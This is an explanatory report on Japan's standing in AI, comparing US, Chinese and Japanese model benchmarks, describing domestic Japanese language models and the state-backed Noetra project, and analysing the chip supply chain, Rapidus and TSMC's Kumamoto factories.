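On a benchmark with a difficulty of 150 and a slope of 0.2, for example, a model at 140 should score 12%, a model at 150 should score 50% and a model at 160 should score 88%. Models tested on different benchmarks can be placed on the same scale if the benchmarks overlap enough. The scale is anchored by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) at 130 and GPT-5 (August 2025) at 150.

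Epoch AI reported in November 2026 that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had set a record of 174 on the index that month and that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had roughly tied it. Every model at the top of the index since 2023 has come from the United States. Chinese models trailed US models by an average of seven months, with a range of 4 to 14 months, according to an Epoch AI comparison with data to about December 2025. For 2026, Epoch AI found that open-weight models, the best of which are mostly Chinese, trailed closed models by an average of four months, or 8 points.

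The number of months a score gap represents depends on how fast the top score is rising. Epoch AI found that it had risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, a rate at which an 8-point gap would represent seven months of progress. But the top score rose by about 20 points in the year to November 2026, so the same gap now represents less than five months. The UK's AI Security Institute compared two Chinese open-weight models with earlier closed ones and estimated a similar gap of four to seven months. For most of 2025 its estimate was six to ten months, according to NDTV's *Chinese AI Innovations Like Kimi K3 and Qwen3.8 Max*.

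The testing company Artificial Analysis publishes a second scale, the Intelligence Index. Its current version combines nine tests and gives heavy weight to long tasks, such as office work with documents and programming in a terminal.

| Model | Developer | Country | Intelligence Index, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | United States | 65 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Moonshot | China | 46 |
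| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | DeepSeek | China | 33 |
| GLM-5.3 | Z.ai | China | 32 |
| Mistral Large 4 | Mistral | France | 26 |
| Nemotron 3.5 Super VL | Nvidia | United States | 14 |

All the scores except the first come from Artificial Analysis's list of eleven open-weight models, which would leave out any stronger Chinese model with private weights. Even so, China looks further behind here than on the ECI, and much of its standing depends on one company, Moonshot, whose model is 13 points ahead of the next Chinese one. These scores can't be converted into a lag in months, because Artificial Analysis changes the tests from version to version. On an older version, Moonshot's Kimi K3 ranked third in the world in July 2026, behind Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol (scaling01, 2026, *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*).

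That release led to headlines such as Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026). The claim was based partly on tests in which people look at two results and vote for the better one. Kimi K3 scored 1,679 for front-end code (the visible part of websites), and Fable 5 scored 1,631, according to The Decoder's *Moonshot's Kimi K3 outperforms Fable 5 in frontend code*. Under the usual formula for such ratings, a lead of 48 points means that voters would prefer Kimi's work in 57% of pairs:

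$$\frac{1}{1+10^{-48/400}} \approx 0.57$$

Kimi K3 scored about 39% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of expert-level math problems, while some OpenAI and Anthropic models scored close to 90%. In Moonshot's own table, Kimi K3 beats Fable 5 on only 12 of 35 benchmarks.

Stanford HAI's AI Index put the gap between the top American and Chinese models at 2.7% in the spring, according to Caixin Global's *US and China Reach Near Parity in AI Model Performance, Report Finds* (2026). This is probably a percentage of a voting-based rating. If so, it means little, because such ratings have no natural zero. Kimi K3's lead in front-end code is also about 3%.

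### An estimate for Japan

None of the eleven models on the Artificial Analysis list is Japanese, and no Japanese model is among the leaders on the ECI. Comparisons with older foreign models give a rough idea of where Japanese models would rank.

The National Institute of Informatics (NII), a public research institute in Tokyo, released LLM-jp-4 in April 2026 and reported that the model beat OpenAI's GPT-4o on some tests of Japanese. Epoch AI gives GPT-4o an ECI score of about 130. The best American model reached that level in June 2024, 29 months before November 2026.

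The online retailer Rakuten released a much larger model, Rakuten AI 3.0, in March 2026. It appears to be adapted from DeepSeek-V3, whose March 2025 version scored 136.5 on the ECI. American developers passed that score in September 2024, 26 months before November 2026.

Both estimates could easily be off by half a year or more. The first may understate Japan's lag, because LLM-jp-4 did well on some Japanese tests but may not match GPT-4o in programming or mathematics. The second may overstate it, because Rakuten's extra training may have improved on DeepSeek's model.

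Newer Japanese models are probably better. The Tokyo startup Sakana AI announced Namazu Small on 25 November 2026, and its average test score was higher than that of an Nvidia model four times its size, according to 日本時事新聞's *サカナAI、300億パラメータの「Namazu Small」 4倍規模のNVIDIAモデルも試験平均で上回る* (2026). Nemotron 3.5 Super VL, an Nvidia model of that size, scores 14 on the Intelligence Index. If Namazu Small is about as strong, it is far behind Kimi K3.1 Pro, which scores 46 but has about a hundred times as many parameters.

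### The domestic models

A Japanese company can train a large language model (LLM) from scratch, or it can use continued pretraining, which further trains someone else's finished model on, say, Japanese text. It can also do only the post-training, the last stage, which changes how a model responds. Companies call the resulting models "domestic" in all these cases.

The table lists recent models, though the companies update them often. For commercial models, it gives the version that the government's Digital Agency chose for a trial in March 2026, if the agency chose one.

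| Developer | Model | Parameters | Starting point |
|---|---|---|---|
| NTT | tsuzumi 2 | 30 billion | from scratch |
| SoftBank | Sarashina2 mini | 70 billion | from scratch |
| Preferred Networks | PLaMo 2.0 Prime | 31 billion | from scratch |
| NEC | cotomi v3 | not published | from scratch |
| NII | LLM-jp-4 | 8 billion and 32 billion | from scratch |
| Fujitsu | Takane | 32 billion | models from Cohere (Canada) |
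| Rakuten | Rakuten AI 3.0 | about 700 billion | DeepSeek-V3 (China) |
| Sakana AI | Namazu Small | 30 billion | Nemotron 3 Nano (Nvidia, United States) |

Most of these models are small. At one byte per parameter, a 30-billion-parameter model takes up 30 gigabytes and fits on a single H100 chip, which has 80 gigabytes of memory. Kimi K3.1 Pro has 2.8 trillion parameters and would need at least 18 such chips even at half a byte per parameter. NTT, the former telephone monopoly, designed tsuzumi 2 to run on one chip so that hospitals, banks and local governments could keep it in their own buildings. NTT says the model matches much larger open-weight models in Japanese.

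One customer is the city of Ibaraki, near Osaka. In October 2026 it began a trial with the regional company NTT West, using an all-domestic model for administrative work in some of the city's primary and junior high schools. The trial will last until March 2027, according to クラウド Watch's *茨木市とNTT西日本、国産プライベートLLMを活用した小中学校向け校務AIの実証を開始* (2026).

SoftBank has trained a model with about 460 billion parameters but sells one with 70 billion. Preferred Networks, a Tokyo startup that also designs AI chips, trained a 100-billion-parameter model in 2024 and then moved to smaller ones that are cheaper to run. Its translation model has been available to government officials since late 2025. NEC sells cotomi mainly as part of larger IT projects for companies and public offices, and Fujitsu does much the same with Takane.

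These companies keep the weights of their main commercial products private, although SoftBank and Preferred Networks have published some other models. NII publishes much more because its purpose is research. It leads LLM-jp, an open community of universities and companies, and releases training data as well as weights. This lets outside researchers check what went into LLM-jp-4, which they can't do for closed American models or for most Chinese open-weight ones.

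The economy ministry has supported many of these developers since 2024 through GENIAC, a program that mostly pays for computing time. The ministry chose 10 organizations in the first round, 20 in the second and 24 in the third. Recipients have included NII, Preferred Networks, Sakana AI and Rakuten. The grants let startups train models they could not otherwise have afforded, but also divided a modest amount of computing power among many projects.

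The government is also becoming a customer. It has given about 180,000 officials access to an AI platform called Gennai, and the Cabinet Office promises in the draft AI Basic Plan to make active use of domestic models on it. The Digital Agency is testing seven models, including those of NTT, SoftBank, NEC, Fujitsu and Preferred Networks. Fujitsu's is built on a Canadian model, and another of the seven, from the KDDI subsidiary ELYZA, is built on an American one, Meta's Llama.

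### Rakuten AI 3.0 and DeepSeek

Rakuten presented its model, which had GENIAC support, as the largest high-performance one in Japan. Within hours of the release, users found that a configuration file listed DeepSeek-V3's architecture, and the parameter count matched too. Rakuten had said it drew on the best of the open-source community, but its announcement did not name DeepSeek. After complaints, it reportedly added DeepSeek's license notice to the files.

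The reuse itself was legitimate, since DeepSeek's license allows anyone to modify and redistribute the model if they keep the copyright notice. The complaint was about the label. DeepSeek used about $3.4 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP to train V3, according to Epoch AI. The model activates 37 billion parameters for each token, so even a trillion tokens of additional training in Japan would take only

$$6 \times 3.7 \times 10^{10} \times 10^{12} \approx 2.2 \times 10^{23}\ \text{FLOP}$$

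or about 6% of the original amount. Most of the work in such a model is Chinese, whatever the additional training achieves.

Sakana AI discloses which models it builds on. 日本時事新聞 reports that it took the pretrained version of Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Nano and did everything from continued pretraining to post-training itself. Its first Namazu models, in the spring of 2026, included a DeepSeek model that Sakana had retrained to answer questions about Chinese politics that the original refused.

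Companies that build on downloaded weights depend on the foreign developer only for new versions, because nobody can take the weights back. If DeepSeek or Nvidia stopped publishing weights, Rakuten and Sakana could keep using their current models, but these would fall behind quickly at the present pace of progress. A company that retrains a model without having seen its original training data also can't be sure it has removed every unwanted behavior.

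### Tests in Japanese

The largest foreign models are better than Japan's domestic models in Japanese as well. The top five in Artificial Analysis' *Japanese Language* comparison, which lists models from early 2026 and before, all come from Google and Anthropic, with scores of 93 or 94. Japanese companies often argue that their models understand Japanese better than foreign ones do, and that may be true of models of similar size.

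This comparison is weak evidence about small differences because it uses a multiple-choice exam that exists in many languages, and scores of 93 and 94 are close to the maximum. A model could score very well and still write a clumsy business letter or misunderstand a Japanese tax form.

Several Japanese groups have designed tests to cover such gaps. NII offers a dataset on Japanese culture, a broad set of language tasks and a public leaderboard, described in its *Assessing the Japanese Language Understanding Capabilities of LLMs* (2025). The Swallow LLM leaderboard focuses on difficult benchmarks and runs every model under conditions as uniform as possible. Uniform conditions matter because an LLM's answers depend heavily on the settings and the wording of the prompt, so a developer testing its own model can gain several points by choosing favorable ones.

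The best-known ranking is Nejumi, from the Japanese branch of the software company Weights & Biases. It scores foreign and domestic models on ability in Japanese and on safety. Through 2025, models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google took the top places, and domestic models did best in the categories for smaller models.

Large foreign models do well in Japanese because most of what they learn carries over between languages. A model that can solve a physics problem in English can usually solve it in Japanese, even if only a few percent of its training text was Japanese. Domestic models still have some advantages in privacy and in cost, since many of them split Japanese text into fewer tokens. A company considering a domestic model only for the quality of its Japanese should probably test a foreign model first.

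### Noetra

The government's main response to the gap is Noetra, the SoftBank-led company with the planned cluster of about 27,500 Rubin chips. The economy ministry selected it on 30 June 2026 to receive about ¥390 billion in the first fiscal year and up to ¥1 trillion in total, according to News On Japan's *METI to Provide 1 Trillion Yen to SoftBank Alliance and Others*.

The ¥1 trillion is evidently the "around US$6 billion" in CNA's *Japan plans sovereign AI model, 10 million AI robots* (2026) and other English-language reports. It is a maximum, spread over five years. *Noetra's CEO calls his robot AI startup a 'last chance' for Japan* (Stan, 2026) puts the firm pledge for the first year at ¥387.3 billion, or about $2.3 billion at the same exchange rate. At the price of recent American data centers, about $84,000 per Blackwell chip, a cluster of 27,500 chips would also cost about $2.3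 billion, and Rubin chips are probably more expensive. Hardware could therefore take up a large part of the public money.

Sony, SoftBank, NEC and Honda are the core members. Stan counts 44 investors besides these four, but NEC's launch announcement, *Noetra Launches Full-Scale R&D for Japan-Developed Multimodal Foundation Model* (2026), gives 44 as the total and names 42 of them. The named investors include the robot makers Fanuc and Yaskawa, three large banks, Nippon Steel and most of the developers in the table above (Fujitsu, Rakuten, Preferred Networks and Sakana AI). NTT and Toyota are not on the list.

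Many of Noetra's engineers are on loan from the core members, Preferred Networks and the public research institute AIST. Noetra also plans joint research with 13 institutions, including the Institute of Science Tokyo, Cambridge and Oxford, according to 台灣產經新聞網's *日本44家巨頭結盟共組「Noetra」，斥資兆圓打造國家級AI平台，確立技術主權！* (2026).

The schedule runs to fiscal 2030:

- In fiscal 2026, which ends in March 2027, Noetra wants to start producing a reasoning model for text, with good Japanese and the ability to follow instructions.
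- Construction of the cluster in Sakai should start in April 2027, and operation in June 2028. Stan gives its power as 140 MW.
- By fiscal 2028, the model should handle text, images, video and audio together.
- In fiscal 2030, the company is aiming for what it calls "Real-world Native AI", which would understand space and physical properties well enough to control machines.

Noetra plans to release its models in stages. Japanese companies should get broad access, within the limits of the revised foreign exchange and trade law, according to 快科技's *黄仁勋亲临站台 软银索尼本田等44家日企联手搞AI* (2026).

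In November 2026 the project was in its fifth month of full-scale research and was using computing power from existing operators in Japan. Its first model was due the following spring, and construction in Sakai was five months away.

### The case for and against a new national model

Noetra's chief executive, Hironobu Tamba, who left SoftBank to run it, calls the project a last chance for Japan. Critics can reasonably reply that it is already too late. When the Sakai cluster opens in June 2028, it will have at most about a sixth of the computing power that Colossus 2 had in November 2026. Noetra's first text model will have to compete with free open-weight models. If the estimate of a two-year gap is right, Noetra would need to improve much faster than the American companies just to get as close to them as China is now.

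How the company is organized may also be a problem. Engineers on loan usually expect to return to their employers, and the 44 shareholders, from insurers to steelmakers, will want different things from the same model. Most of the leading American and Chinese developers are single companies that can drop a failed approach within days.

Noetra's supporters do not expect it to build the best general model. According to a *Nikkei* report summarized by 快科技, Japan is concentrating on factories because it finds it increasingly hard to catch up in the most advanced models. Tamba talks of a "third option" alongside American and Chinese AI.

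Japanese factories record how tools wear, heat up and vibrate, signs that skilled workers have long used to improve quality. 商傳媒's *日本斥資兆元啟動國產AI計畫 聚焦製造業優勢突圍美中競爭* (2026) describes these unpublished records as the basis of Japan's domestic AI strategy.

But companies can use good factory data without a new foundation model. A machine-tool maker could download an open-weight model and train it on its own records, on its own premises, without sharing the data. The argument favors Noetra only if existing models are a poor starting point for such data, or if many companies agree to pool records that none of them would give to a foreign company. The first is plausible for vibration and force measurements, which are rare in the training data of general models. The second is the harder condition for Noetra to meet, because Fanuc, Yaskawa and the machine-tool makers compete with one another. Noetra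 has not announced which data each shareholder has promised to contribute.

Security is a better reason to train from scratch. A government that wants to use AI in power stations and military logistics has to worry about hidden behavior in foreign weights, and nobody can yet inspect a large model thoroughly enough to rule it out. For these uses, a weaker model with a known history may be better than a stronger one without it. But NTT, NEC and NII already offer such models, so the security argument supports domestic training in general more than it supports a ¥1 trillion project.

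The most convincing argument for training large models in Japan may be the skills that engineers gain. Developers rarely publish how they choose data mixtures or handle hardware failures and unstable runs, so engineers learn this mainly by training large models themselves. If the supply of good open-weight models ended in 2028, a country with a few hundred such engineers could respond faster than one that had only adapted foreign models. On this view, Noetra could be worthwhile even if its models were never among the best. But ¥1 trillion is a lot to spend on training engineers, and the benefit depends on their staying in Japan.

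### How China closed much of its gap

China has developed its AI with far fewer good chips than the United States, which makes it an obvious example for Japan to follow. It did so partly by making models more efficient. Kimi K3.1 Pro, for example, uses a mixture-of-experts design that activates only 104 billion of its 2.8 trillion parameters for each token. Estimated at six FLOP per active parameter, its training compute per token is about 1/27 of what it would be if all parameters were active. Western companies use the same design, but Chinese developers had a stronger reason to push it further.

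Epoch AI estimates that Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking, released in November 2025, took about $4.2 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP to train, while xAI's Grok 4, released four months earlier, took perhaps $5 \times 10^{26}$ FLOP, more than a hundred times as much. They scored 145 and 147 on the ECI, respectively. The compute estimate for Grok 4 is speculative, and Moonshot could learn from methods that others had already discovered. Still, SoftBank's CHIE-4 cluster could perform the training computation for Kimi K2 Thinking in about two weeks. Japan had enough hardware for such a model in 2025, but no Japanese company produced one.

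The final training run is only part of the cost of developing a model, since developers also use a lot of computing power on earlier experiments. Chinese developers reduce the cost of these experiments for one another by publishing weights and detailed technical reports, so a method that works at DeepSeek can appear in Moonshot's next model. They also compete fiercely for users at home. Japan's developers have mostly built small models for business customers, who want reliability and a low price and do not pay for frontier performance.

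American officials put more emphasis on distillation, in which a developer sends many questions to a stronger model and trains its own model on the answers. This works best for post-training, because the answers replace examples that experts would otherwise have to write. OpenAI and Anthropic prohibit customers from using their models' outputs to build competitors, but the technique itself is common and not illegal.

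In February 2026 Anthropic accused the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of holding more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. In September three American security agencies accused six Chinese companies of industrial-scale distillation, The Next Web reported. Chinese officials had defended distillation in July as a standard technique, according to Reuters. An American official told Reuters that Washington considers it the main reason for the narrower gap, while two people familiar with the Chinese developers called it one factor among several.

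The second view fits the evidence better. If the 16 million exchanges Anthropic counted averaged 1,000 tokens each, they would total 16 billion tokens, about 0.1% of the nearly 15 trillion that DeepSeek used to pretrain V3. Such data can improve a model's answers a lot, but only if the developer already has a strong model to train. Distillation also doesn't easily explain how Kimi K3 outperformed every American model in front-end code, though it may explain why Chinese models keep coming out a few months after American ones.

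Japan could copy the efficient designs, which are public, and parts of the Noetra plan amount to an attempt to match Moonshot and DeepSeek's concentration of talent. Copying the alleged distillation would be riskier for Japanese companies than for Chinese ones. OpenAI and Anthropic don't officially offer their services in China, so Chinese developers have little access to lose, whereas SoftBank and most other large Japanese companies are paying customers or partners of American AI companies.

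Japanese developers can distill open-weight models, and many licenses allow it, but the strongest of these models is Chinese. On the Artificial Analysis list, Kimi K3.1 Pro scores 46, while the best American open-weight model, Inkling 2 Small from the startup Thinking Machines, scores 31. A Japanese developer that avoids Chinese models for security reasons has to distill a considerably weaker one.

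## Chip supply, what Japan makes and what it must buy

The 27,500 Rubin chips that Noetra plans to buy will come from an American designer, a Taiwanese factory and memory makers based in South Korea or the United States. Japanese companies will supply much of what goes into making them, including wafers, chemicals and machines. Japan is strong at the beginning and end of chip production but very weak in the middle, where companies make AI processors and memory.

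Japanese companies' share of world chip sales fell from about half in 1988 to about 10% by 2019. South Korean rivals undercut them in memory chips, and Japan's electronics groups mostly kept both design and manufacturing in-house while American designers outsourced production to Taiwan. Japan's makers of chipmaking materials and machines did better because they could sell to the successful foreign chipmakers.

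### From design to server

Engineers first design a chip's circuits with specialized software, nearly all of it American. Nvidia dominates the design of AI chips. Japan's few designers, such as Preferred Networks and Fujitsu, have a negligible share of the AI chip market. Japan's strongest asset in chip design is SoftBank's majority stake in the British company Arm, whose processor designs Nvidia uses alongside its AI chips.

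Wafer makers melt very pure silicon, grow it into a single crystal and slice it into discs 300 millimeters across. Two Japanese companies, Shin-Etsu Chemical and Sumco, make about half of the world's supply. A blank wafer costs roughly $100, while one carrying finished advanced chips sells for around $20,000. Chipmakers could therefore easily afford to pay more for wafers, but Japan earns little from them compared with what TSMC and Nvidia earn from the finished chips.

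The factory then builds the circuits in layers. It coats the wafer with photoresist, a chemical that changes when light hits it. A lithography machine projects a pattern onto the coated wafer through a plate called a mask. A developing fluid washes away part of the photoresist, and other machines etch the uncovered areas or fill them with new material. An advanced chip needs dozens of these cycles.

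The finest layers of a chip require extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, with a wavelength of 13.5 nanometers (billionths of a meter). Only the Dutch company ASML sells EUV lithography machines, but Japanese companies supply equipment and materials used with them. Tokyo Electron makes the adjoining machines that apply and develop the photoresist, and Screen makes many of the machines that clean the wafers between steps. Lasertec makes the only machines that inspect finished EUV masks with EUV light, and Hoya and AGC supply the blank plates for those masks.

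TSMC, the Taiwanese contract chipmaker, does this work for nearly all leading AI chips. Each chip also needs high-bandwidth memory. SK Hynix and Samsung of South Korea and Micron of the United States make almost all of it, and no Japanese company makes any in volume. Japan's Kioxia makes flash memory, which stores data in AI servers but is far too slow to replace high-bandwidth memory. Micron makes memory in Hiroshima, at factories it acquired after the Japanese company Elpida went bankrupt, and plans to make high-bandwidth memory there.

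Packaging joins the processor and memory on a base that connects them to the rest of the server. Ibiden makes many of these bases for Nvidia. The insulating film inside them comes almost entirely from Ajinomoto, a food company that developed it from its work on amino acid chemistry. Resonac supplies films and adhesives for stacking memory chips. Advantest's machines then test the chips, and Taiwanese companies assemble most of the servers.

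The shares below are rounded from company and industry estimates, which define markets differently. They cover each product's whole market unless the table specifies otherwise.

| Product or step | Leading suppliers | Japanese companies' share |
|---|---|---|
| AI chip design | Nvidia (US), about 80% of sales in 2025 | under 1% |
| Design software | Synopsys, Cadence (US), Siemens (Germany), about 75% in 2024 | almost none |
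| Silicon wafers | Shin-Etsu about 30%, Sumco about 25%, early 2020s | over half |
| Photoresist | JSR, Tokyo Ohka Kogyo, Shin-Etsu, Fujifilm | about 90% in the early 2020s |
| EUV lithography | ASML (Netherlands), 100% | none |
| Photoresist coating and developing machines | Tokyo Electron | about 90% in 2024 |
| Wafer-cleaning machines | Screen | Screen alone over a third, early 2020s |
| Mask inspection with EUV light | Lasertec | nearly 100% in 2024 |
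| Contract chipmaking | TSMC (Taiwan), about 70% in mid-2025 | very small |
| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix about 60% in mid-2025, then Micron and Samsung | none |
| Flash memory | Samsung, SK Hynix, Kioxia | about 15% in 2025 |
| Insulating film for processor packages | Ajinomoto | over 95% in the early 2020s |
| Chip testers | Advantest, Teradyne (US) | over half in 2024 |

Most of these Japanese companies benefit from the AI boom wherever the data centers are. In its draft AI Basic Plan, the Cabinet Office notes that their market is growing rapidly and calls for Japan to become even harder to replace in chips, equipment and materials. But their sales do not give Japan any AI chips, and Japanese buyers must wait their turn for them like buyers elsewhere.

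### Rapidus

Rapidus is the government's attempt to bring advanced fabrication back to Japan. Toyota, Denso, Sony, NTT, NEC, SoftBank, Kioxia and the bank MUFG founded the company in 2022 to make 2-nanometer chips in Chitose, Hokkaido, for other companies. "2-nanometer" is the name of a chip generation, and no part of the chip is that small. TSMC and Samsung already produce chips of this generation.

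Its transistors have a gate-all-around design. A transistor is a switch, and its gate turns the current in a narrow channel on and off. In the previous design the gate touched the channel on three sides, and in this one it surrounds the channel. This reduces leakage, so engineers can make the switch smaller without wasting as much power. But the design is harder to manufacture, because the factory has to deposit material evenly in the tiny gaps between stacked sheets of silicon.

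Rapidus's process comes from IBM, which demonstrated a 2-nanometer chip at its research center in Albany, New York, in 2021. Rapidus sent engineers there to develop the process further and ordered EUV machines from ASML. Rapidus started its pilot line in Chitose in April 2025 and had a working transistor by July. IBM no longer has factories for mass-producing chips, so Rapidus has to work out for itself how to scale a laboratory process up to thousands of wafers a month.

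Rapidus's main selling point is speed. Some steps in a normal factory process wafers in large batches, which is cheap but means that wafers are held until a batch fills. Rapidus wants to process every wafer individually at every step and use data from each one to correct the next. According to *Rapidus株式会社の実施計画の概要*, an outline of the business plan from the economy ministry (METI), this should shorten development and delivery, mainly for customers that want custom chips in modest numbers.

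#### Public money

Under the plan, 2-nanometer production requires about ¥2.6 trillion for research and ¥1.6 trillion for equipment. The next generation, 1.4 nanometers, would require at least ¥3 trillion more. Rapidus hopes to raise about ¥1 trillion from private shareholders and borrow more than ¥2 trillion, partly with state guarantees.

By April 2026 the state had approved about ¥2.4 trillion, according to TrendForce's *Rapidus Reportedly Launches Back-End Prototype Line* (2026). Reuters puts the total at about $15 billion. Almost all of it seems to be research funding, because the plan's research payments add up to nearly the same amount (about ¥1.7 trillion through fiscal 2025 and ¥630 billion for fiscal 2026). Even the maximum funding for Noetra is less than half of the total.

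The state also bought ¥100 billion of Rapidus shares in February 2026. METI's *Rapidus株式会社の事業の進捗状況について* (2026) reports that 32 companies invested ¥167.6 billion, more than the forecast ¥130 billion. This private investment is only about a sixth of the private share capital Rapidus wants.

The government limits its normal voting rights in Rapidus to one percentage point more than those of the largest private shareholder, partly so that politics does not put off foreign customers. If the company got into serious trouble, the government could convert other shares to gain up to about two-thirds of the votes. It also holds a "golden share", which lets it veto decisions such as dissolving the company.

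#### Progress by December 2026

| | Plan | Late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2-nanometer transistor | working prototype in 2025 | worked in July 2025 |
| Memory cells on the chip | working by summer 2026 | deadline reportedly missed |
| Packaging pilot line | running in fiscal 2025 | in full operation by April 2026 |
| Design kit for cars and robots | fiscal 2026 | early 2027 at the earliest |
| Design kit for AI data centers | fiscal 2026 | around 2028 |
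| Production of standard chips | October 2027 to March 2028 | target unchanged |
| Production of high-end AI chips | October 2027 to March 2028 | fiscal 2028 or later |

The missed deadline concerns SRAM, the fast memory that a processor uses for data it needs immediately. An SRAM cell usually has six transistors, and a large processor has hundreds of millions of cells or more. The transistors have to be very small and very similar, because a slight mismatch can make a cell lose its data. Shilov (2026), in *Rapidus reportedly struggles to produce working SRAM on its 2nm node*, describes integrating working transistors into memory cells as considerably harder than making the transistors.

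Rapidus responded to the November reports by saying that its research details were confidential and that it was still working toward production in late fiscal 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Rapidus Says It Is Still Targeting Fiscal 2027 Mass Production* (2026). On 3 December it split the production schedule, and a Reuters report in 凤凰网's *日本Rapidus因AI拉高客户要求推迟尖端芯片量产* (2026) quotes a spokesperson as saying that potential customers keep raising their technical requirements because AI is advancing quickly.

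A process design kit is the set of rules and component models that a chip designer needs to design for a particular factory. Rapidus had planned to release one kit for chips used in cars and robots and another for AI data center chips in the same fiscal year. *Rapidus Delays Mass Production of High-End AI Chips to 2028* (Faisal, 2026) summarizes a *Nikkei* report that the data center kit needs more complex circuits and will take until about 2028.

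Under the plan METI published, Rapidus was to win orders from designers of AI data center chips first and expand into cars and robots later. It will now start with cars and robots. Carmakers take years to approve a new chip and rarely need the most advanced process, so early orders will probably be small.

### Yield, customers and cost

Yield is the share of chips on a wafer that work. In a simple model, defects land on the wafer at random, and a chip works only if none lands on it. With $D$ defects per square centimeter and a chip of area $A$, the yield is

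$$Y = e^{-AD}$$

At 0.5 defects per square centimeter, 61% of chips with an area of 1 square centimeter work, but only 2% of chips with an area of 8 square centimeters do. The two main pieces of silicon in Nvidia's newest AI chips are each about the larger size. At 0.1 defects per square centimeter, 90% of the small chips and 45% of the large ones work. Designers can rescue some large chips by switching off damaged sections, so real yields are higher. Still, a factory with a new process has good reason to make small chips first.

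Rapidus's yield is secret. METI's outside reviewers examine the figures, but the ministry leaves them out of its published documents to protect the company's competitive position. In April the ministry reported that research was proceeding smoothly and as planned, months before Rapidus reportedly missed the SRAM deadline. The official progress reports are therefore weak evidence of Rapidus's progress.

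The defense of Rapidus's phased schedule is that TSMC also offers different kits for different uses and starts with easier products, according to the *Nikkei* report as relayed by *Global Times*. But TSMC started 2-nanometer production with Apple, which buys enormous numbers of phone chips, while Rapidus had no committed customer for large volumes in July 2026, according to *Rapidus fab roadmap examined* (James, 2026).

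Rapidus was in talks with more than 60 companies in April and had given about ten of them rough price estimates. Chip designers often keep such talks private. TrendForce reports that Rapidus planned to produce the first customer-designed 2-nanometer test chips by late 2026, and the results should help those customers decide whether to order.

The best-known potential order is from Fujitsu, which plans to have Rapidus make a chip for running AI models on its later 1.4-nanometer process. A state agency is expected to pay about two-thirds of the initial ¥58 billion development cost, according to Design & Reuse's *Fujitsu plans dedicated 1.4nm AI chip manufactured entirely in Japan by Rapidus* (2026). The order would be weak evidence of commercial demand because the government would be paying for both the factory and much of Fujitsu's design work.

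Domestic demand alone could not sustain Rapidus's factory, so the company needs foreign customers even if every Japanese AI developer buys from it. Rapidus plans to increase production from 6,000 wafers a month to 25,000 within about a year, according to Tom's Hardware's *Rapidus targets mass 2nm chip production in 2027, quadruples capacity ramp up*. About 60 pieces of silicon the size of those in Nvidia's chips fit on one wafer. At a yield of 45%, the main silicon for all 27,500 of Noetra's chips would take around 2,000 wafers, or ten days of production at the starting capacity.

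If the factory ran at its full capacity of 25,000 wafers a month for five years, the ¥4.2 trillion invested in the 2-nanometer generation would work out to roughly ¥2.8 million, or $17,500, per wafer. TSMC reportedly charges about $30,000 for a 2-nanometer wafer, which would leave some room for wages, chemicals and electricity. At half capacity, the investment alone would come to about $35,000 per wafer.

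Rapidus does not have to recover all of that from customers, because the state is paying for most of the research. Production equipment alone costs about $6,700 per wafer if the factory is full and $13,300 if it is half full. Rapidus could survive on those terms, with taxpayers bearing most of the loss. Its target of positive operating cash flow in fiscal 2029 now looks difficult, because that is at most about a year after AI chip production starts.

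The strongest commercial argument for Rapidus is that chip buyers have few alternatives. Rapidus estimated in 2025 that world supply of 2-nanometer chips would fall 10–30% short of demand in 2030. This forecast helps Rapidus raise money, but METI says other sources found gaps of a similar size. Chip designers also worry about depending on factories in Taiwan. But Samsung and Intel are competing for the same dissatisfied TSMC customers, and both have decades of experience in mass production.

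Falling behind at 2 nanometers would matter less if Rapidus caught up later. According to TrendForce (2025), Rapidus wants to start building a second factory in fiscal 2027 and produce 1.4-nanometer chips in 2029, while TSMC aims to produce them in the second half of 2028. Rapidus's chief technology officer hopes to narrow the gap with TSMC to about six months by the 1-nanometer generation. These dates look optimistic after the December delay, because engineers usually learn to make one generation reliably before moving on to the next.

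The economy minister, Ryosei Akazawa, said in October 2026 that the government was ready to support Rapidus until it became financially viable. This reassures customers who fear that Rapidus might go out of business, but it also makes it harder for the government to end its support if the results are poor.

### TSMC in Kumamoto

TSMC may well make advanced AI chips in Japan before Rapidus does. Its first factory in Kumamoto, on the southern island of Kyushu, has been in production since December 2024. It makes 28- to 12-nanometer chips for cameras, cars and industrial machines. Sony, Denso and Toyota own minority stakes in the company that runs it. These chips are several generations too old for leading AI processors, but before the factory opened, the most advanced chips Japan could make were of about the 40-nanometer generation.

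TSMC originally planned to make 6- and 7-nanometer chips at its second Kumamoto factory. In February 2026 its chief executive, C. C. Wei, told Takaichi that the company now intended to make 3-nanometer chips there, with production expected around 2028. Nvidia's Rubin AI chips use TSMC's 3-nanometer process, so the factory could in principle produce silicon for top AI chips. However, TSMC has not promised to use it for that, and by 2028 Nvidia will probably have moved its best products to a newer process.

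The government offered TSMC about ¥1.2 trillion for the two factories, half of what it has approved for Rapidus. In return it gets a supplier with proven yields and plenty of customers. It does not get control, because TSMC decides which orders go to Kumamoto and the factory depends on TSMC's engineers and masks from Taiwan. If China blockaded Taiwan, Kumamoto could probably keep making existing products for a while, but packaging them as AI chips would be difficult, since most of the necessary capacity is also in Taiwan.

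Rapidus would give Japan more control over its chip supply, but it still depends on a process licensed from an American company, American design software and Dutch lithography machines. Notebookcheck reports that Rapidus planned to install ten of ASML's EUV scanners. If the United States or the Netherlands stopped supplying parts and software, Rapidus would have trouble within months.

### The United States and China

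American companies design most of the world's AI chips. They have long depended on Taiwan to make them, but that is changing. TSMC began making wafers for Nvidia's Blackwell chips in Arizona in 2025 and has pledged $165 billion for factories, packaging and research in the United States. Samsung is building a factory in Texas, and Intel makes chips of roughly the 2-nanometer generation in Arizona. The American government took a stake of about 10% in Intel in August 2025.

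Like Japan, the United States is trying to fill a gap in advanced chipmaking, but it has two big advantages. Nvidia, Apple and other American companies can fill the new factories with orders, and Intel has made advanced processors for decades. The factories still need Japanese photoresist, wafers and machines, so each new one increases Japanese suppliers' sales.

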